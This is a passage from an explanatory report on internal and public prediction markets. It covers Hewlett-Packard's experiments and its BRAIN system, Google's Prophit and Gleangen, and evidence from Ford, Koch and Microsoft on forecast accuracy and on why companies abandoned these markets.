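Private exchanges also don't need officials to want their forecasts. They make their money from fees charged to the many people who now enjoy betting. Trading on Polymarket and Kalshi rose from $1.8 billion in April 2025 to $23.8 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center figures that Oyer cites. Newspapers quote the exchanges' prices, which gives them a public defence that the designers of the Pentagon's market never had.

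The moral objection was probably also weaker because private companies offered the bets. In 2003 Dorgan could blame the government for offering them itself, but when a company offers a contract on a foreign leader, the United States has only failed to forbid it. Schiff accordingly complained in 2026 about a "wild West" without regulation, and his first charge was that exchanges disregarded national security.

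There is little sign that the public came to accept the contracts themselves. In 2026, as in 2003, senators from both parties objected to them in much the same terms, and a voice vote suggests that few senators wanted to defend bets on war. Stopping the contracts had become more costly, but it would still cost the exchanges little. The $3.8 billion that Schwarz counted over more than two years is about five days of trading at the April 2026 rate, and roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume comes from sports. Novig, a smaller rival, lists only sports markets. Sports betting also made Polymarket and Kalshi big enough to carry war contracts for years.

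## Hewlett-Packard's internal markets

Bets on computer sales offend almost nobody, so Hewlett-Packard (HP) only had to persuade its own managers to use its internal markets, not defend them to senators. Lew Platt, who ran the company for most of the 1990s, said that HP would be three times more productive "if only HP knew what HP knows". According to *Boardroom Markets*, a chapter of the book *Oracles*, the remark became a mantra for supporters of such markets. HP's researchers built two systems to collect what employees knew. Both seem to have forecast at least as well as the company's usual methods, but neither spread beyond a few groups of staff.

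### The first experiment

In 1996 HP's research laboratory began a joint project with the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Between October 1996 and May 1999, Kay-Yut Chen of HP and Charles Plott, a Caltech economist, ran twelve markets, which they describe in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms* (Chen and Plott 2002). Plott had already shown in laboratory experiments that well-designed markets can pool scattered information. Part of their funding came from DARPA, the agency behind the Policy Analysis Market.

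The first market predicted the size of the staff's profit-sharing bonus. The other eleven predicted monthly sales of eight products, usually three months ahead, because HP had little use for shorter-range forecasts. The paper calls the products A to H. Chen told BusinessWeek (2006) that the markets predicted workstation sales, but Coughlan, Gates and Arkes (2011), in *Innovations in Defense Acquisition*, describe them as printer markets.

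For each question, the researchers divided the possible results into eight to ten ranges and created a $1 event contract for each. Each market lasted a week and opened only from 11am to 1pm and from 4.30pm to 8am, because managers did not want staff trading when they had urgent work to do. HP was also reluctant to let employees lose money, so the researchers gave everyone some cash and contracts to start with.

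Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market. Most worked in marketing or finance, and the researchers chose them because they seemed likely to know different things, such as a big customer's plans or a pricing strategy. About five more came from HP's laboratory. They knew little or nothing about the products, but they gave the others someone to trade with. Every trader had a private lesson of 15 to 20 minutes and then traded under an ID number.

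To get a forecast, Chen and Plott averaged the prices in the last half of the trades and rescaled them to add up to $1, because the prices added up to more than $1 in all twelve markets. In theory, a trader could have made a guaranteed profit by selling one contract on every range, but there was too little trading to do this.

### Six wins out of eight

HP had an official forecast for eight of the twelve questions. The table gives the results by the month each market ran. Sales are in units, except for product A, where they are in dollars on an unstated scale.

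| Product and month of trading | Official forecast | Market forecast | Actual sales | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, November 1996 | 249 | 230 | 220 | Market |
| B, January 1997 | 1,838 | 1,794 | 1,152 | Market |
| C, May 1997 | 1,681 | 1,690 | 1,840 | Market |
| D, May 1997 | 1,501 | 1,512 | 2,210 | Market |
| B, May 1997 | 90 | 97 | 128 | Market |
| C, June 1997 | 2,084 | 1,861 | 2,002 | Official |
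| D, June 1997 | 1,786 | 1,746 | 1,788 | Official |
| E, June 1997 | 119 | 125 | 166 | Market |

The market was closer than the official forecast in six cases, but usually not by much. Its average error was 19.8%, compared with 22.0% for the official forecasts, and about half of that improvement came from product A. Coughlan and colleagues repeat a popular summary in which HP's forecast was wrong by 13% and the market by 6%, but those figures match only product A.

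Eight cases are weak evidence. If the two methods were equally good, the market would win at least six out of eight about 14% of the time. Chen and Plott also tested the size of the errors, and found that luck alone would produce such an advantage between 2% and 8% of the time, depending on how they turned prices into a forecast. Those percentages may be too low, because six of the eight markets ran in May and June 1997, probably with many of the same traders, so anything that misled those traders would have affected several results at once.

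The markets did better at showing whether HP's official forecast was too high or too low. Chen and Plott checked whether traders put more than half of the probability above or below HP's figure, and actual sales fell on the favoured side all eight times. This result is a little fragile. In the June market for product D, traders put 57% of the probability above HP's forecast of 1,786, and sales came in at 1,788. The market's point forecast was 1,746, below HP's, so judged by point forecasts the market got the direction right seven times out of eight. Still, a manager could have used the market as a warning that the official forecast was wrong.

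Paul Hewitt, a Toronto accountant, made a sharper criticism, which appears in *Do businesses need enterprise prediction markets?* on Midas Oracle, a blog about prediction markets. He argued that the market was better at forecasting HP's forecast than at forecasting sales. The table mostly supports him, since the market was closer to the official forecast than to actual sales in six of the eight cases. Hewitt also told Midas Oracle that HP's official forecasters were among the traders. The market may have influenced the official forecasts too. Chen and Plott say that these came out only after trading closed, and they had heard that HP had more than once used the market's activity in preparing them. Either way, the two forecasts were not independent, which makes it hard to say how much the market added.

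The official forecast was also easy to beat. HP used it to set sales quotas and pay, so staff had reasons to skew it. Chen and Plott did not test whether the same twenty people would have done as well if simply asked for their estimates.

### BRAIN

Bernardo Huberman, a physicist who joined HP in 2001, wanted a method that would suit a dozen busy people. With Chen and another HP researcher, Leslie Fine, he designed a system that HP later called BRAIN, for Behaviorally Robust Aggregation of Information in Networks. Chen, Fine and Huberman (2001), in *Forecasting Uncertain Events with Small Groups*, set out the method:

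1. Participants first trade in a small practice market. The program compares the value of each person's holdings with how much that value varies, and uses the ratio to give the person a weight. Cautious players tend to get weights above 1 and gamblers weights below 1.
2. Each person then receives 100 tickets and spreads them over the possible outcomes, with at least one on each. The payment depends on the logarithm of the number of tickets on the correct outcome. In the laboratory, 10 tickets earned 516 units of play money, 50 earned 854 and 90 earned 978.
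3. The program treats the tickets as probabilities, raises each person's probability to the power of their weight, multiplies the results together and rescales them to add up to 1.

The payments reward honesty only from people who are indifferent to risk. A cautious person spreads tickets too evenly, and a gambler puts too many on the favourite. The weights are meant to correct for this. Suppose a cautious manager with a weight of 1.5 gives a 60% chance that chip prices will rise, and a bold one with a weight of 0.5 gives 80%. Their odds are 1.5 to 1 and 4 to 1, and raising each to its manager's weight gives about 1.84 and 2, so the two opinions count almost equally. Multiplying the adjusted odds gives 3.67 to 1, or a 79% chance.

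The researchers tested the method on groups of 8 to 13 Stanford students. They drew balls from an urn in which one of ten letters was three times as common as each of the others, showed each student a few draws and asked which letter was the common one. They then measured how far each forecast was from the forecast of someone who had seen every draw. The table averages the five experiments, and a lower number is better.

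| Method | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Knowing nothing | 1.69 |
| Prices in the trading market | 1.18 |
| Best single student | 1.02 |
| Multiplying the students' probabilities, without weights | 0.51 |
| Multiplying them with weights | 0.40 |

Most of the gain came from dropping the trading. Asking each student for probabilities and multiplying them, with no practice market, cut the distance by more than half compared with market prices. The weights helped in three experiments and hurt in the other two. BRAIN made its real forecasts from a scored survey and used a market only in the warm-up.

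The urn suited this method because each student saw different draws, but managers often hear the same news. If ten of them have heard the same rumour and each gives a 70% chance of a price rise, multiplying their answers gives more than 99.9%, although the group knows no more than any one member. The three researchers published a paper on correcting for shared knowledge in 2004.

### Results in the services division and on memory chips

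The first business trial was in HP Services, which then had revenue of about $12 billion a year. Fourteen finance staff, including Pierre Legoff, the manager who sponsored the trial, bet on monthly revenue and operating profit. Schonfeld reports in *Why gambling at the office pays* that their profit forecasts were 40% more accurate than the official ones, or $10 million to $50 million closer to the actual figure. If that means the error shrank by 40%, the official forecasts were off by roughly $25 million to $125 million. Legoff said that over 12 months the group almost always beat its best individual member.

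By September 2006 Huberman and Fine were also forecasting the price of memory chips. About ten managers already held a monthly conference call where they argued for an hour or more and then voted on an official forecast. Fine said that "the loudest, most obnoxious guy" usually got heard. Seventy HP buyers relied on the official forecast when pricing more than $50 billion of hardware. After the call, the managers and ten colleagues placed their 100 tickets on price ranges, and the quarter's winner received up to $250. BRAIN beat the official forecast in six of the first eight comparisons and tied the other two.

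That is a better record than the first experiment's, but BRAIN had the advantage of coming after the call. Half of the bettors had just taken part in the call, so they could start from its conclusion and correct it. This is a good way to improve a forecast, but it doesn't show that HP could have done without the call. The eight comparisons also came from a trial that had run for only a few months, so they probably overlapped.

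In *Betting to Improve the Odds* (Lohr 2008), Huberman put the improvement on memory chips at "up to 70 percent", a figure for the best case. HP was selling BRAIN to other companies by then, and the figures for both trials come from people who had built or sponsored it. Unlike Chen and Plott, those people gave no list of forecasts and outcomes that outsiders could check.

### Why it did not spread

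Schonfeld writes that Chen could not get senior managers to see the original markets as more than an experiment. Many people found the idea confusing, training took time and trades were rare. Fine said of employees as traders, "You'd be surprised how bad they are at it." She later wrote on Midas Oracle that confusion and lack of interest had led to "a death spiral of disuse and inaccuracy". When few people trade, prices are unreliable, which gives people even less reason to look at the market. HP's last market, in May 1999, had only seven active traders for eight contracts.

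BRAIN fixed much of this. Placing tickets once is easier than trading for a week, and the method needs only about a dozen people. The simpler design probably helped it last longer. The services trial ran for a year, and the memory-chip forecasts ran for most of two years. But BRAIN did not become a standard tool at HP, so confusion can't be the whole explanation.

HP's 2002 merger with the computer maker Compaq also hurt BRAIN. Huberman recalled that he could not get any executive to look at his work at the time, so he kept sending emails and giving talks until some listened. Two leading venture capital firms, Kleiner Perkins and Sequoia, considered building a company around BRAIN, but the deal fell through. Huberman then hoped to make it a separate practice within HP Services, which would sell it to corporate clients. The Swiss telephone company Swisscom tried using it to forecast demand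 for new services such as television on mobile phones. An oil company wanted to use it to predict leaks at its refinery, which would have been an early internal forecast of industrial accidents.

Because HP was selling BRAIN, it had a reason to praise the system apart from its own use of it. Fortune's *Turning an idea farm into a hit factory* (December 2007) presented BRAIN as an example of the work HP's laboratory wanted to encourage. The article also featured a data-centre cooling system that HP expected to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. Inside HP, BRAIN mainly reduced the error in other people's forecasts, a benefit that is much harder to show as revenue.

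Both systems also depended on the people who invented them. Caltech hosted the first markets on its own server, and the researchers trained the traders one by one. Huberman found the sponsors for BRAIN himself. No sales or purchasing department seems to have made running the forecasts part of anyone's regular job, so a researcher who left would have had no assigned replacement. Fine left in August 2008 for Xpree, a start-up that sold forecasting software to companies.

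### When it stopped

The first series ended in 1999. The last market in Chen and Plott's table dates from May 1999, and Chen told BusinessWeek that the series ended that year.

BRAIN's end is harder to date. The latest dated report of HP using it is Lohr's, from 9 April 2008, when the purchasing group was still forecasting chip prices three and six months ahead. Lohr says this forecasting began a year earlier, but Schonfeld had described it in 2006, so the group may have restarted an earlier trial.

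After that, the markets are mentioned only in research publications. A 2010 book chapter, *Advances in Business Analytics at HP Laboratories*, lists prediction markets among the laboratory's activities, and *HP Enterprise Services Uses Optimization for Resource Planning* cites the papers on both systems. Neither shows that employees were still placing bets. HP apparently never announced that BRAIN had closed, and it may have ended when nobody organised the next round.

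## Google's two internal markets

Google has run two internal prediction markets. Prophit opened in April 2005 and faded after its founders left, and Gleangen opened in 2020 and was apparently still running in 2026. Google opened them to the whole company and mixed business questions with ones about films, whereas HP's researchers picked their traders and taught them one at a time. Both of Google's markets drew far more people than HP's did, so they help show whether managers ignore internal markets only because too few people trade.

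### How Prophit worked

Bo Cowgill, a project manager, built Prophit with four colleagues and some help from the economist Hal Varian. Cowgill (2005) explained in *Putting crowd wisdom to work* that they wanted to forecast product launch dates, office openings and other things "of strategic importance to Google".

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) gives the most detailed account of the market. Each question had two to five possible answers, such as three ranges for the number of Gmail users, and each answer had a contract that paid one Gooble, the market's play money, if that answer proved right. Traders could not bet directly against an answer, but they could buy a full set of contracts for one Gooble and sell the one they doubted. For example, a trader who sold the contract on the top Gmail range for 0.40 had paid a net 0.60 Goobles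 to bet on all the other ranges. Google provided no market maker, but several employees wrote trading robots, one of which took part in about half of all trades.

The organisers opened 25 to 30 new markets each quarter and gave everyone a fresh supply of Goobles. At the end of the quarter they exchanged the Goobles for tickets in a raffle with $10,000 of prizes. A raffle discourages reckless bets because each extra Gooble adds about the same small chance of winning, so a bet that loses Goobles on average also lowers the trader's chance of a prize. If only the richest trader won a prize, someone in tenth place would have good reason to stake everything on a long shot.

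About 30% of the markets were for fun, with questions on petrol prices or the quality of the new *Star Wars* film. Other companies avoided such questions, perhaps because they feared looking unserious. At Google, trading in the fun and serious markets rose and fell together, so the fun ones probably didn't draw people away from the business questions. But this doesn't prove that the fun markets attracted traders to the serious ones, since a quiet afternoon at work would increase trading in both.

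Prophit grew quickly and then slowed. In September 2005 Google announced that more than a thousand employees had bid on 146 events, according to *Google aggregates knowledge internally as well*, a post by the Californian research institute IFTF. Two years later 6,425 people had opened an account but only 1,463 had ever traded, even though Google's workforce had nearly doubled in 2006 alone. So most of the traders seem to have joined in the first five months. Cowgill and his co-authors put the prize budget at $25 to $100 per active trader, which means only 100 to 400 people traded in a typical quarter. *Google searches for way to improve business decisions*, an ITBusiness.ca report on a talk Cowgill gave in 2008, gives a total of about 80,000 trades.

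### Too much hope about Google

Prophit's prices predicted outcomes fairly well, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, later found that markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries improved on the companies' expert forecasts. The Prophit traders' main mistake was being too optimistic about Google. The 2008 study could identify which outcome was better for Google in 157 of the 270 markets, and traders overpriced the better outcomes by about 10 percentage points.

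The error was largest in questions with only two answers, where the answer that was better for Google traded at an average of 46% but came true about 20% of the time. Google had run fewer than 80 such markets, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain the traders' over-optimism. Google's share price more than tripled during the study, and most of the rise came in 2005, when the traders were most over-optimistic. If the company had been doing unexpectedly badly, its shares would not have risen so much.

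All of this optimism came from questions whose outcomes Google's staff controlled, such as whether a project would finish on time or an office would open. Cowgill and colleagues found none in questions about demand for Google's products or about outside events. This is a problem for a company that wants early warning of late projects, because the market was most misleading about those, although a manager who knew about the bias could have allowed for it.

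The optimism also increased with the share price. After a day when Google's shares rose by 2 percentage points more than usual, traders overpriced good outcomes by a further 4.4 points, and the effect disappeared a day later. Good news about the company can justify a higher price for a project's success, but it doesn't explain the overpricing. Cowgill told Bloomberg (2008) that employees might also do their jobs differently on such days, for instance by working longer hours or giving job candidates higher scores.

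New employees were the most optimistic, while experienced traders tended to bet against the optimism and profit. The market's biases shrank over the two and a half years, perhaps because more of its traders had experience. If so, most companies that tried such markets saw only the worst forecasts, because they dropped the markets after a short trial.

### Neighbours who bet alike

Google had the coordinates of every desk at four American sites, and its employees moved desks about once every 90 days. The researchers used these records, with names removed, to study how opinions spread through the company. For each trade, they checked which contracts the buyer's and seller's neighbours already held.

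A trader was 12% to 20% more likely to be buying an outcome than selling it if a colleague 10 feet away had already bet on it. The effect weakened with distance across the floor, but a five-foot partition between two desks made no difference. People on different floors of the same building traded no more alike than people in different cities.

The bets of current neighbours matched, probably because people influenced each other after they moved rather than because like-minded people ended up sitting together. The researchers found little connection between traders' bets and those of people who would become their neighbours three months later. ITBusiness.ca reported that people took about six weeks to start trading like those around them. It also reported that colleagues on one project did not trade alike if they sat apart. This goes further than the study, which found that working relationships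 mattered too, though much less than distance.

More than two-thirds of Prophit's 1,463 traders worked at the headquarters in Mountain View, California, and programmers were more likely than other staff to take part. The market therefore had fewer independent opinions than traders, so a shared rumour could distort its prices much as it could distort HP's BRAIN forecasts.

Cowgill told his audience that the results supported Google's policy of seating people close together. Varian and Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had recommended "Pack Them In" as a rule for managing skilled staff in 2005, so the finding confirmed what managers already believed. The support is weaker than it sounds, because many of the bets had little to do with people's main jobs. The researchers point out that employees may discuss such things only with whoever is nearby. They may still share important information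 with distant colleagues.

### The late executive hire

Prophit did apparently lead managers to make one decision. Dan Schwarz, who built Gleangen, described it in a 2024 Asterisk article, which readers quoted in mfro's Hacker News thread *The death and life of prediction markets at Google*. For six quarters in a row, Google had set a goal of filling a particular senior post. Prophit's traders thought the company was very unlikely to fill it on time.

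An executive told a company-wide meeting that the betting had been "extremely harsh" and joked, to laughter, about being "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing". Managers then made what the article calls "some hard decisions" and filled the post on time.

The traders didn't need secret information to set that price, since six missed deadlines were reason enough to expect a seventh. Few employees would have said so to a senior executive in a meeting, but an anonymous market let them do it without risk. Schwarz joined Google in 2014, according to Collier's interview *Behind the scenes*, so he must have learned of the episode from others. Cowgill gave a similar example in his 2008 talk, in which Prophit's prices suggested that a project was behind schedule and a manager who looked into it found some glitches.

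The forecast about the hire scored poorly on the usual measure of accuracy, with a Brier score of 0.81 if the price was 10%. It turned out wrong because managers acted on it, which was presumably what the founders hoped for. A company that judged its market only by accuracy would count this forecast as a failure, even though it was the market's greatest success.

Readers on Hacker News objected that people who bet on a delay lost Goobles because the executives listened to them. One commenter argued that informed traders would learn to avoid questions that managers could influence, so the market would be least reliable on the company's own goals. Another worried that an employee who had bet on a delay might work slowly to win. Schwarz replied that markets can attract people with small stakes and that researchers have found no evidence of manipulation in company markets. He is probably right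 about Prophit, because a few more raffle tickets are not worth risking a career for. Tying bonuses to the bets would make both problems worse.

### How Prophit ended

Google also planned to offer Prophit to the public. *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* (Schwarz, 2024) attributes the failure of that plan to legal and political difficulties over online gambling in the United States. The law was simpler inside the company, because employees put none of their own money at risk. *The promise of prediction markets* (Dye, 2008), a McKinsey Quarterly discussion with people from Google and the retailer Best Buy, describes uncertainty about gambling and securities law as one of the two main obstacles to these markets. The other is that they challenge a company's ideas about expertise and power.

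Prophit had no permanent team, which a public product would probably have needed, so it depended on the enthusiasts who had built it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on forecasting, reports that the founders left and nobody really knew what to do with the market. One of them, Patri Friedman, later worked on plans for new self-governing cities, and by 2013 Cowgill was at the University of California, Berkeley. HP's markets had the same weakness, although Google had attracted hundreds of traders without teaching them individually.

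Sources disagree about when Prophit closed. Schwarz and Taylor (2021), in *Creating a prediction market on Google Cloud*, a post on Google's own site, say that it ran from 2005 to 2007. An AI-generated abstract of Schwarz's 2024 article says that Google abandoned it in 2011. The 2007 date is probably too early. The Dartmouth, the student newspaper at Zitzewitz's college, still described employees placing bets in January 2008, in *Google employees place bets Zitzewitz analyzes data*, and so did ITBusiness.ca later that year. The 2007 date may come from the published study, whose data end in September of that year.

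Trading therefore continued into 2008, and 2011 is the best available date for the end of the whole project. Nobody seems to have published the date of the last trade, so Prophit may have been inactive for much of the time between 2008 and 2011.

### Varian's problem

Varian, who became Google's chief economist, gave a different reason why Prophit was of limited use. In an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, he said the company most wanted forecasts on its most sensitive questions. Putting those questions to a market might have broken the US Securities and Exchange Commission's insider-trading rules.

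Suppose a dozen people know that Google is negotiating to buy a smaller company. The finance department wants to know how likely the deal is to go through, so it opens a market, and the price settles at 85%. Everyone who sees the price learns that the talks exist and will probably succeed. Any of them could then illegally buy the smaller company's shares before the announcement, using information Google supplied. Even if nobody traded in the market, the question alone would reveal the talks.

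If Google limited the market to the dozen people who already know about the deal, they would rarely find anyone to trade with, and the market could not collect information from the rest of the company. A scored survey would work better. Each of the twelve could privately give a probability, as the managers did in HP's BRAIN system, and only the person in charge would see the combined answer. This would avoid spreading the secret, but it would still leave out everyone who doesn't know about the deal.

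Outside markets have since made leaks easier to exploit. In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google employee over Polymarket bets that allegedly relied on confidential company data on search trends (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*). Search trends seldom move a share price by themselves, so in 2005 an employee would have had few ways to profit from them. Today an employee who sees an internal forecast may be able to bet on the same event elsewhere, which makes many more subjects risky for an internal market.

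Varian's problem explains why Prophit couldn't cover takeovers, but not why managers made so little use of its forecasts of launch dates and Gmail user numbers, which Google was willing to show to all its staff.

### Gleangen

Schwarz and colleagues started Gleangen in 2020, when the pandemic had made planning difficult. They designed it so people could take part without thinking about trading. An employee can click to say that a probability, date or number should be higher or lower than the current consensus, or enter a range and a confidence level.

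Gleangen turns each range into an offer to buy and an offer to sell. Someone who puts the chance of an office reopening by June at 30% to 40% is offering to buy "yes" at 30 and sell it at 40. If a colleague then enters 50% to 60%, their offer to buy at 50 matches the first person's offer to sell at 40, and the program makes a bet between them. Higher confidence makes the bet larger. Gleangen displays the range between the best unmatched offers as the consensus, because nobody wants to bet further within it. This design hides most of the trading, which HP's staff had found confusing.

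Any employee can propose a question. Most people write questions badly, so moderators review each one and rewrite it if people could dispute the result. Schwarz told Collier that writing and settling good questions is still one of the main bottlenecks in forecasting, and that most bad questions are too trivial, because good forecasters all reach the same answer after half an hour of research.

Schwarz and Taylor counted more than 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees by December 2021, an average of about 17 each. They also published a calibration chart for the first 200 probability questions, which grouped the questions by the consensus at five times, from six months to one week before the answer was known.

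They called the market "fairly accurate", which is about as much as the chart can support. If the 200 questions were spread evenly over ten bands, each band would have only 20. In a band around 70%, about 14 events should happen, but 12 or 16 would be unsurprising, so the chart couldn't distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 80%. Using the same questions at five dates adds little independent evidence. The chart also doesn't compare Gleangen with any other forecast. Like HP with BRAIN, Google had something to sell, since the post invited other organisations to contact it about building a similar platform on its cloud service.

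| | Prophit | Gleangen |
|---|---|---|
| Running | April 2005 to 2008 or later, abandoned by 2011 | 2020 to at least 2024, and apparently still in 2026 |
| People | 1,463 traders by September 2007 | More than 10,000 by December 2021 |
| Activity | About 80,000 trades | More than 175,000 predictions |
| Way of betting | Buying and selling contracts | Entering a range, or clicking "higher" or "lower" |
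| Rewards | Raffle with $10,000 of prizes a quarter | Leaderboard and badges, plus prizes such as iPads |
| Reported use | A late hire, a delayed project | Employees planning for the return to the office |

More traders did not bring more attention from executives. Google employees told Astral Codex Ten around the end of 2021 that they saw no evidence of executives paying much attention to Gleangen when making decisions. Its most popular use was among ordinary staff who wanted to know when they would have to return to the office, and a few also consulted it about their careers. Staff asking about the return had a decision to make and no better source, because executives had not yet set the date.

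Nearly three years later, little seems to have changed. According to Schwarz's article, the team was still refining its approach in August 2024 to make Gleangen useful to senior management. The team had probably not succeeded if it was still working on this after four years, although one Hacker News reader took the article to mean that the market had become an official source of information for executives.

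Schwarz, Gleangen's founder, left Google in 2022, but in 2026 he still described it in Asterisk as Google's current market. Because he no longer works there, this is only moderate evidence that people still use it. If they do, Gleangen has lasted at least as long as Prophit did and, unlike Prophit, has survived its founder's departure.

### Questions about rivals

Schwarz concluded that his team had asked about the wrong company. They had asked whether Google would add large language models to Gmail by spring 2023, and how large the next version of LaMDA, Google's language model, would be. He thinks the executives would rather have known whether Microsoft would add such models to Outlook, and how large OpenAI's next GPT model would be.

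A forecast about one of Google's own projects causes problems that a forecast about Microsoft does not. A low price on a Google launch date is a public judgement on the project's manager, who may have promised that date to a superior. The superior then has to confront the manager or ignore the price. The manager can also prove the forecast wrong by adding staff or launching something unfinished. A forecast that Microsoft will launch late embarrasses nobody at Google, and Google's staff can do little to change the date.

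The Prophit data give this lesson some independent support, since traders were over-optimistic about Google's own projects but showed no such bias about outside events. Questions about rivals also avoid most of Varian's problem, because Google employees' guesses about Microsoft don't reveal Google's secrets. But one Hacker News commenter pointed out that people at competing technology companies often know each other, so a trader could get information from a friend at the rival, or even arrange the outcome with them.

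The main disadvantage is that Google gives up the best reason for having an internal market, which is that its employees know things about Google that outsiders do not. Most of them know little more about Microsoft than a well-informed reader of the technology press, and a public forecasting site could ask a larger crowd the same question.

Better questions alone would probably not have interested executives either. Prophit also asked about competitors, including whether Apple would release a Mac with an Intel chip, but the only decisions anyone has linked to its forecasts concerned Google's own hiring and projects.

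## Why companies dropped markets that forecast well

Hewlett-Packard and Google were two of many companies that tried internal markets. In *Corporate Applications of Prediction Markets* (The Journal of Prediction Markets, 2009), the economist Koleman Strumpf put the number at more than a hundred in about a decade. Yagudin and colleagues, of the forecasting group Samotsvety, name 27 of them, from Boeing to the Russian search company Yandex. Most of these markets did not last, even though the forecasts were mostly good where researchers could check them.

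### Google, Ford and Koch Industries

The best evidence comes from Cowgill and Zitzewitz, who compared markets at three companies with forecasts by the companies' own experts. Google's market, Prophit, was open to all staff. Ford ran its markets from May to December 2010 for employees in marketing, engineering and design, and 902 of them traded. Koch Industries, a private company that refines oil and makes chemicals and paper, started its markets in March 2008, and 57 of the 58 people it invited took part. Ford and Koch used Inkling's software, which included Hanson's market maker.

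Ford has long employed specialists to forecast the weekly sales of its models. Its traders bet on the same figures for six models over 13 weeks, and the researchers compared each official forecast with the market's forecast from just before it came out. Google and Koch had no official forecasts for comparison. Their organisers asked an expert, such as the manager in charge of Gmail, to divide the possible results into ranges that seemed equally likely, and the middle of those ranges was the expert's forecast. Koch also ran contracts on whether a figure would pass a level it seemed to have a 50% chance of passing.

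| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject compared | Demand for Google's products | Weekly sales of six models | Economic statistics |
| Rival forecast | Ranges set by an expert | Official sales forecast | Ranges or a 50% level set by an expert |
| Size of comparison | 52 markets | 78 forecasts | 481 markets |
| Cut in squared error | 27% | 26% | 8% to 9% |
| Cut in typical error | 15% | 14% | 4% to 5% |
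| Chance of such a gap if both methods were equally good | Under 0.01% | 10% | 0.2% |

The paper's summary gives the improvement as up to 25%, but that figure is for squared error, and a manager would notice a smaller gain. The typical error in the table is the square root of the average squared error. If Ford's specialists typically missed a week's sales by 500 trucks, the market would have missed by about 430.

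Ford offers the fairest comparison, because its specialists took their work seriously and almost none of the traders could see the official forecast. Its result is also the least certain, since luck could produce a gap that large one time in ten. The results for Google and Koch are statistically firmer, but the experts there only had to choose a few ranges and may have put less effort into it. Ford's specialists also knew things that its traders did not. The combination that best fitted actual sales gave the market a weight of 0.67 and the official forecast 0.38, so Ford would have forecast best by using both.

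Some of the pricing errors were predictable. Google's traders were too optimistic about their company and seem to have overreacted to news. In a question with five possible ranges, a contract trading at 40 cents was worth only about 35 cents on average. Both errors had almost disappeared by the end of the two and a half years of data. Ford's sales traders also overreacted at first but had stopped by the end of their 13 weeks. One very inaccurate market in the first week accounts for part of their early error.

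The prices improved partly because experienced traders at Ford, like those at Google, bet against these errors. Successful traders were also more likely to keep trading than unsuccessful ones. At Google, a project's team members and their friends made about 10% of the trades and tended to bet on success. Programmers at headquarters and in New York, who often knew the subject well but didn't work on the project, bet against it. Koch's prices were well calibrated from the start.

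### Siemens and Microsoft

Siemens ran a market on whether it would deliver a software project on time. Traders concluded that it would certainly miss the deadline, while the company's usual planning tools suggested that it could still meet it. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, whom Yagudin and colleagues quote, describe this as one of several real-money company markets that had only 20 to 60 traders and in which the company put up some of the money. Staff in this case knew more than the plan showed, but we can't tell from one project how often such a market would be right.

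Microsoft asked the same kind of question many more times. According to *Bet on It!* (Cherry, 2007), this began in August 2004, when a manager asked the researcher Todd Proebsting to predict when a team would finish a piece of testing software. The official launch date was November. Proebsting offered six contracts, from "before November" to "later than February", and gave each trader $50. The traders included the software's developers and the programmers waiting to use it.

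*Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007), a talk by one of the organisers, reports that Microsoft had run 12 schedule markets in six product groups by late 2007. Berg called them "extremely accurate, sometimes uncannily so". The date with the highest price was usually right, and when it was wrong, the true date was usually next to it. Near misses are weaker evidence than they sound, because a random guess among six dates would be right or one place out 44% of the time. Microsoft had too little data to score the markets properly, and often had no other forecast to compare them with. The accuracy of its markets on other subjects varied with how many people traded and how much they knew.

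### Accurate forecasts that nobody needed

In 2015 the economist Alex Tabarrok covered the study of Google, Ford and Koch in a post on the blog Marginal Revolution titled *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well*. Information Transfer Economics (2015) reports that Hanson replied that it depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued the markets. The same thing had happened at Microsoft. Berg said that most groups there found their market an interesting experiment, but the early adopters had not made markets part of their business.

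According to Berg, managers had no interest in a market on their project's schedule when the project was on time, and no time for it when the project was late. Yagudin and colleagues add that a team may take the same steps to catch up whatever the forecast is. In both cases, an accurate forecast can be useless to the company.

Ford had the opposite experience with a second set of markets, in which traders bet on whether a new feature would reach a set level of interest in a focus group. Over the 15 days that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study, prices were on average 11 percentage points too high, and features with mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the required level. Yet Ford said in 2011 that the trading had helped it decide against a bicycle carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner. Because the traders were too generous, a feature that even they disliked was probably a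 bad idea. Ford had to choose which features to build anyway, so a rough forecast was useful.

In these cases, accuracy was not enough to make a forecast useful, and it was not always necessary. The cases do not show why companies failed to find uses for accurate forecasts. In *Discussion of Microsoft PredictionPoint* (2007), a response to Berg's talk, Hanson proposed listing the possible reasons for this lack of interest, working out where their predictions differ, and checking them against cases. Few companies have said why they stopped, but the known cases rule out any single explanation.

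### Managers' authority

According to Yagudin and colleagues, Hanson thinks prediction markets are too disruptive because they remove people's excuses. A manager who misses a deadline can normally blame bad luck, but that is harder if a price on the company's internal website had shown a 10% chance of success for months. The economist Paul Rhode argued in The Journal of Prediction Markets that people in an organisation get power from information that only they control and won't easily give it up.

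If this explains the closures, we would expect companies to close markets that forecast trouble with their own projects and keep those on outside events. Several cases fit. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked for a market to be closed or limited after it forecast trouble with a project. One of those projects, which the researchers could not name, became "a high-profile debacle". Microsoft stopped one market on a project's schedule before its closing date because it was undermining management.

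*How employees who bet can guide a company's future* (Taylor, 2010) gives two more examples, both from Crowdcast, a company that sold market software. Employees of a video-game maker predicted review scores 32% more accurately than its marketing staff, and more senior employees predicted less accurately. The games company did not want its name published. In a trial at a maker of household lubricant, the market beat the official forecast on every measure, but Crowdcast lost the contract because the manufacturer's head of sales, a 20-year veteran, ignored the results.

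The four closures are weaker evidence than they seem, because nobody has counted the markets that forecast trouble and stayed open. Cowgill and Zitzewitz also suggest less selfish reasons for closing a market. If senior managers already know about a problem, the people who learn of it from the market are mainly other staff, who may lose motivation.

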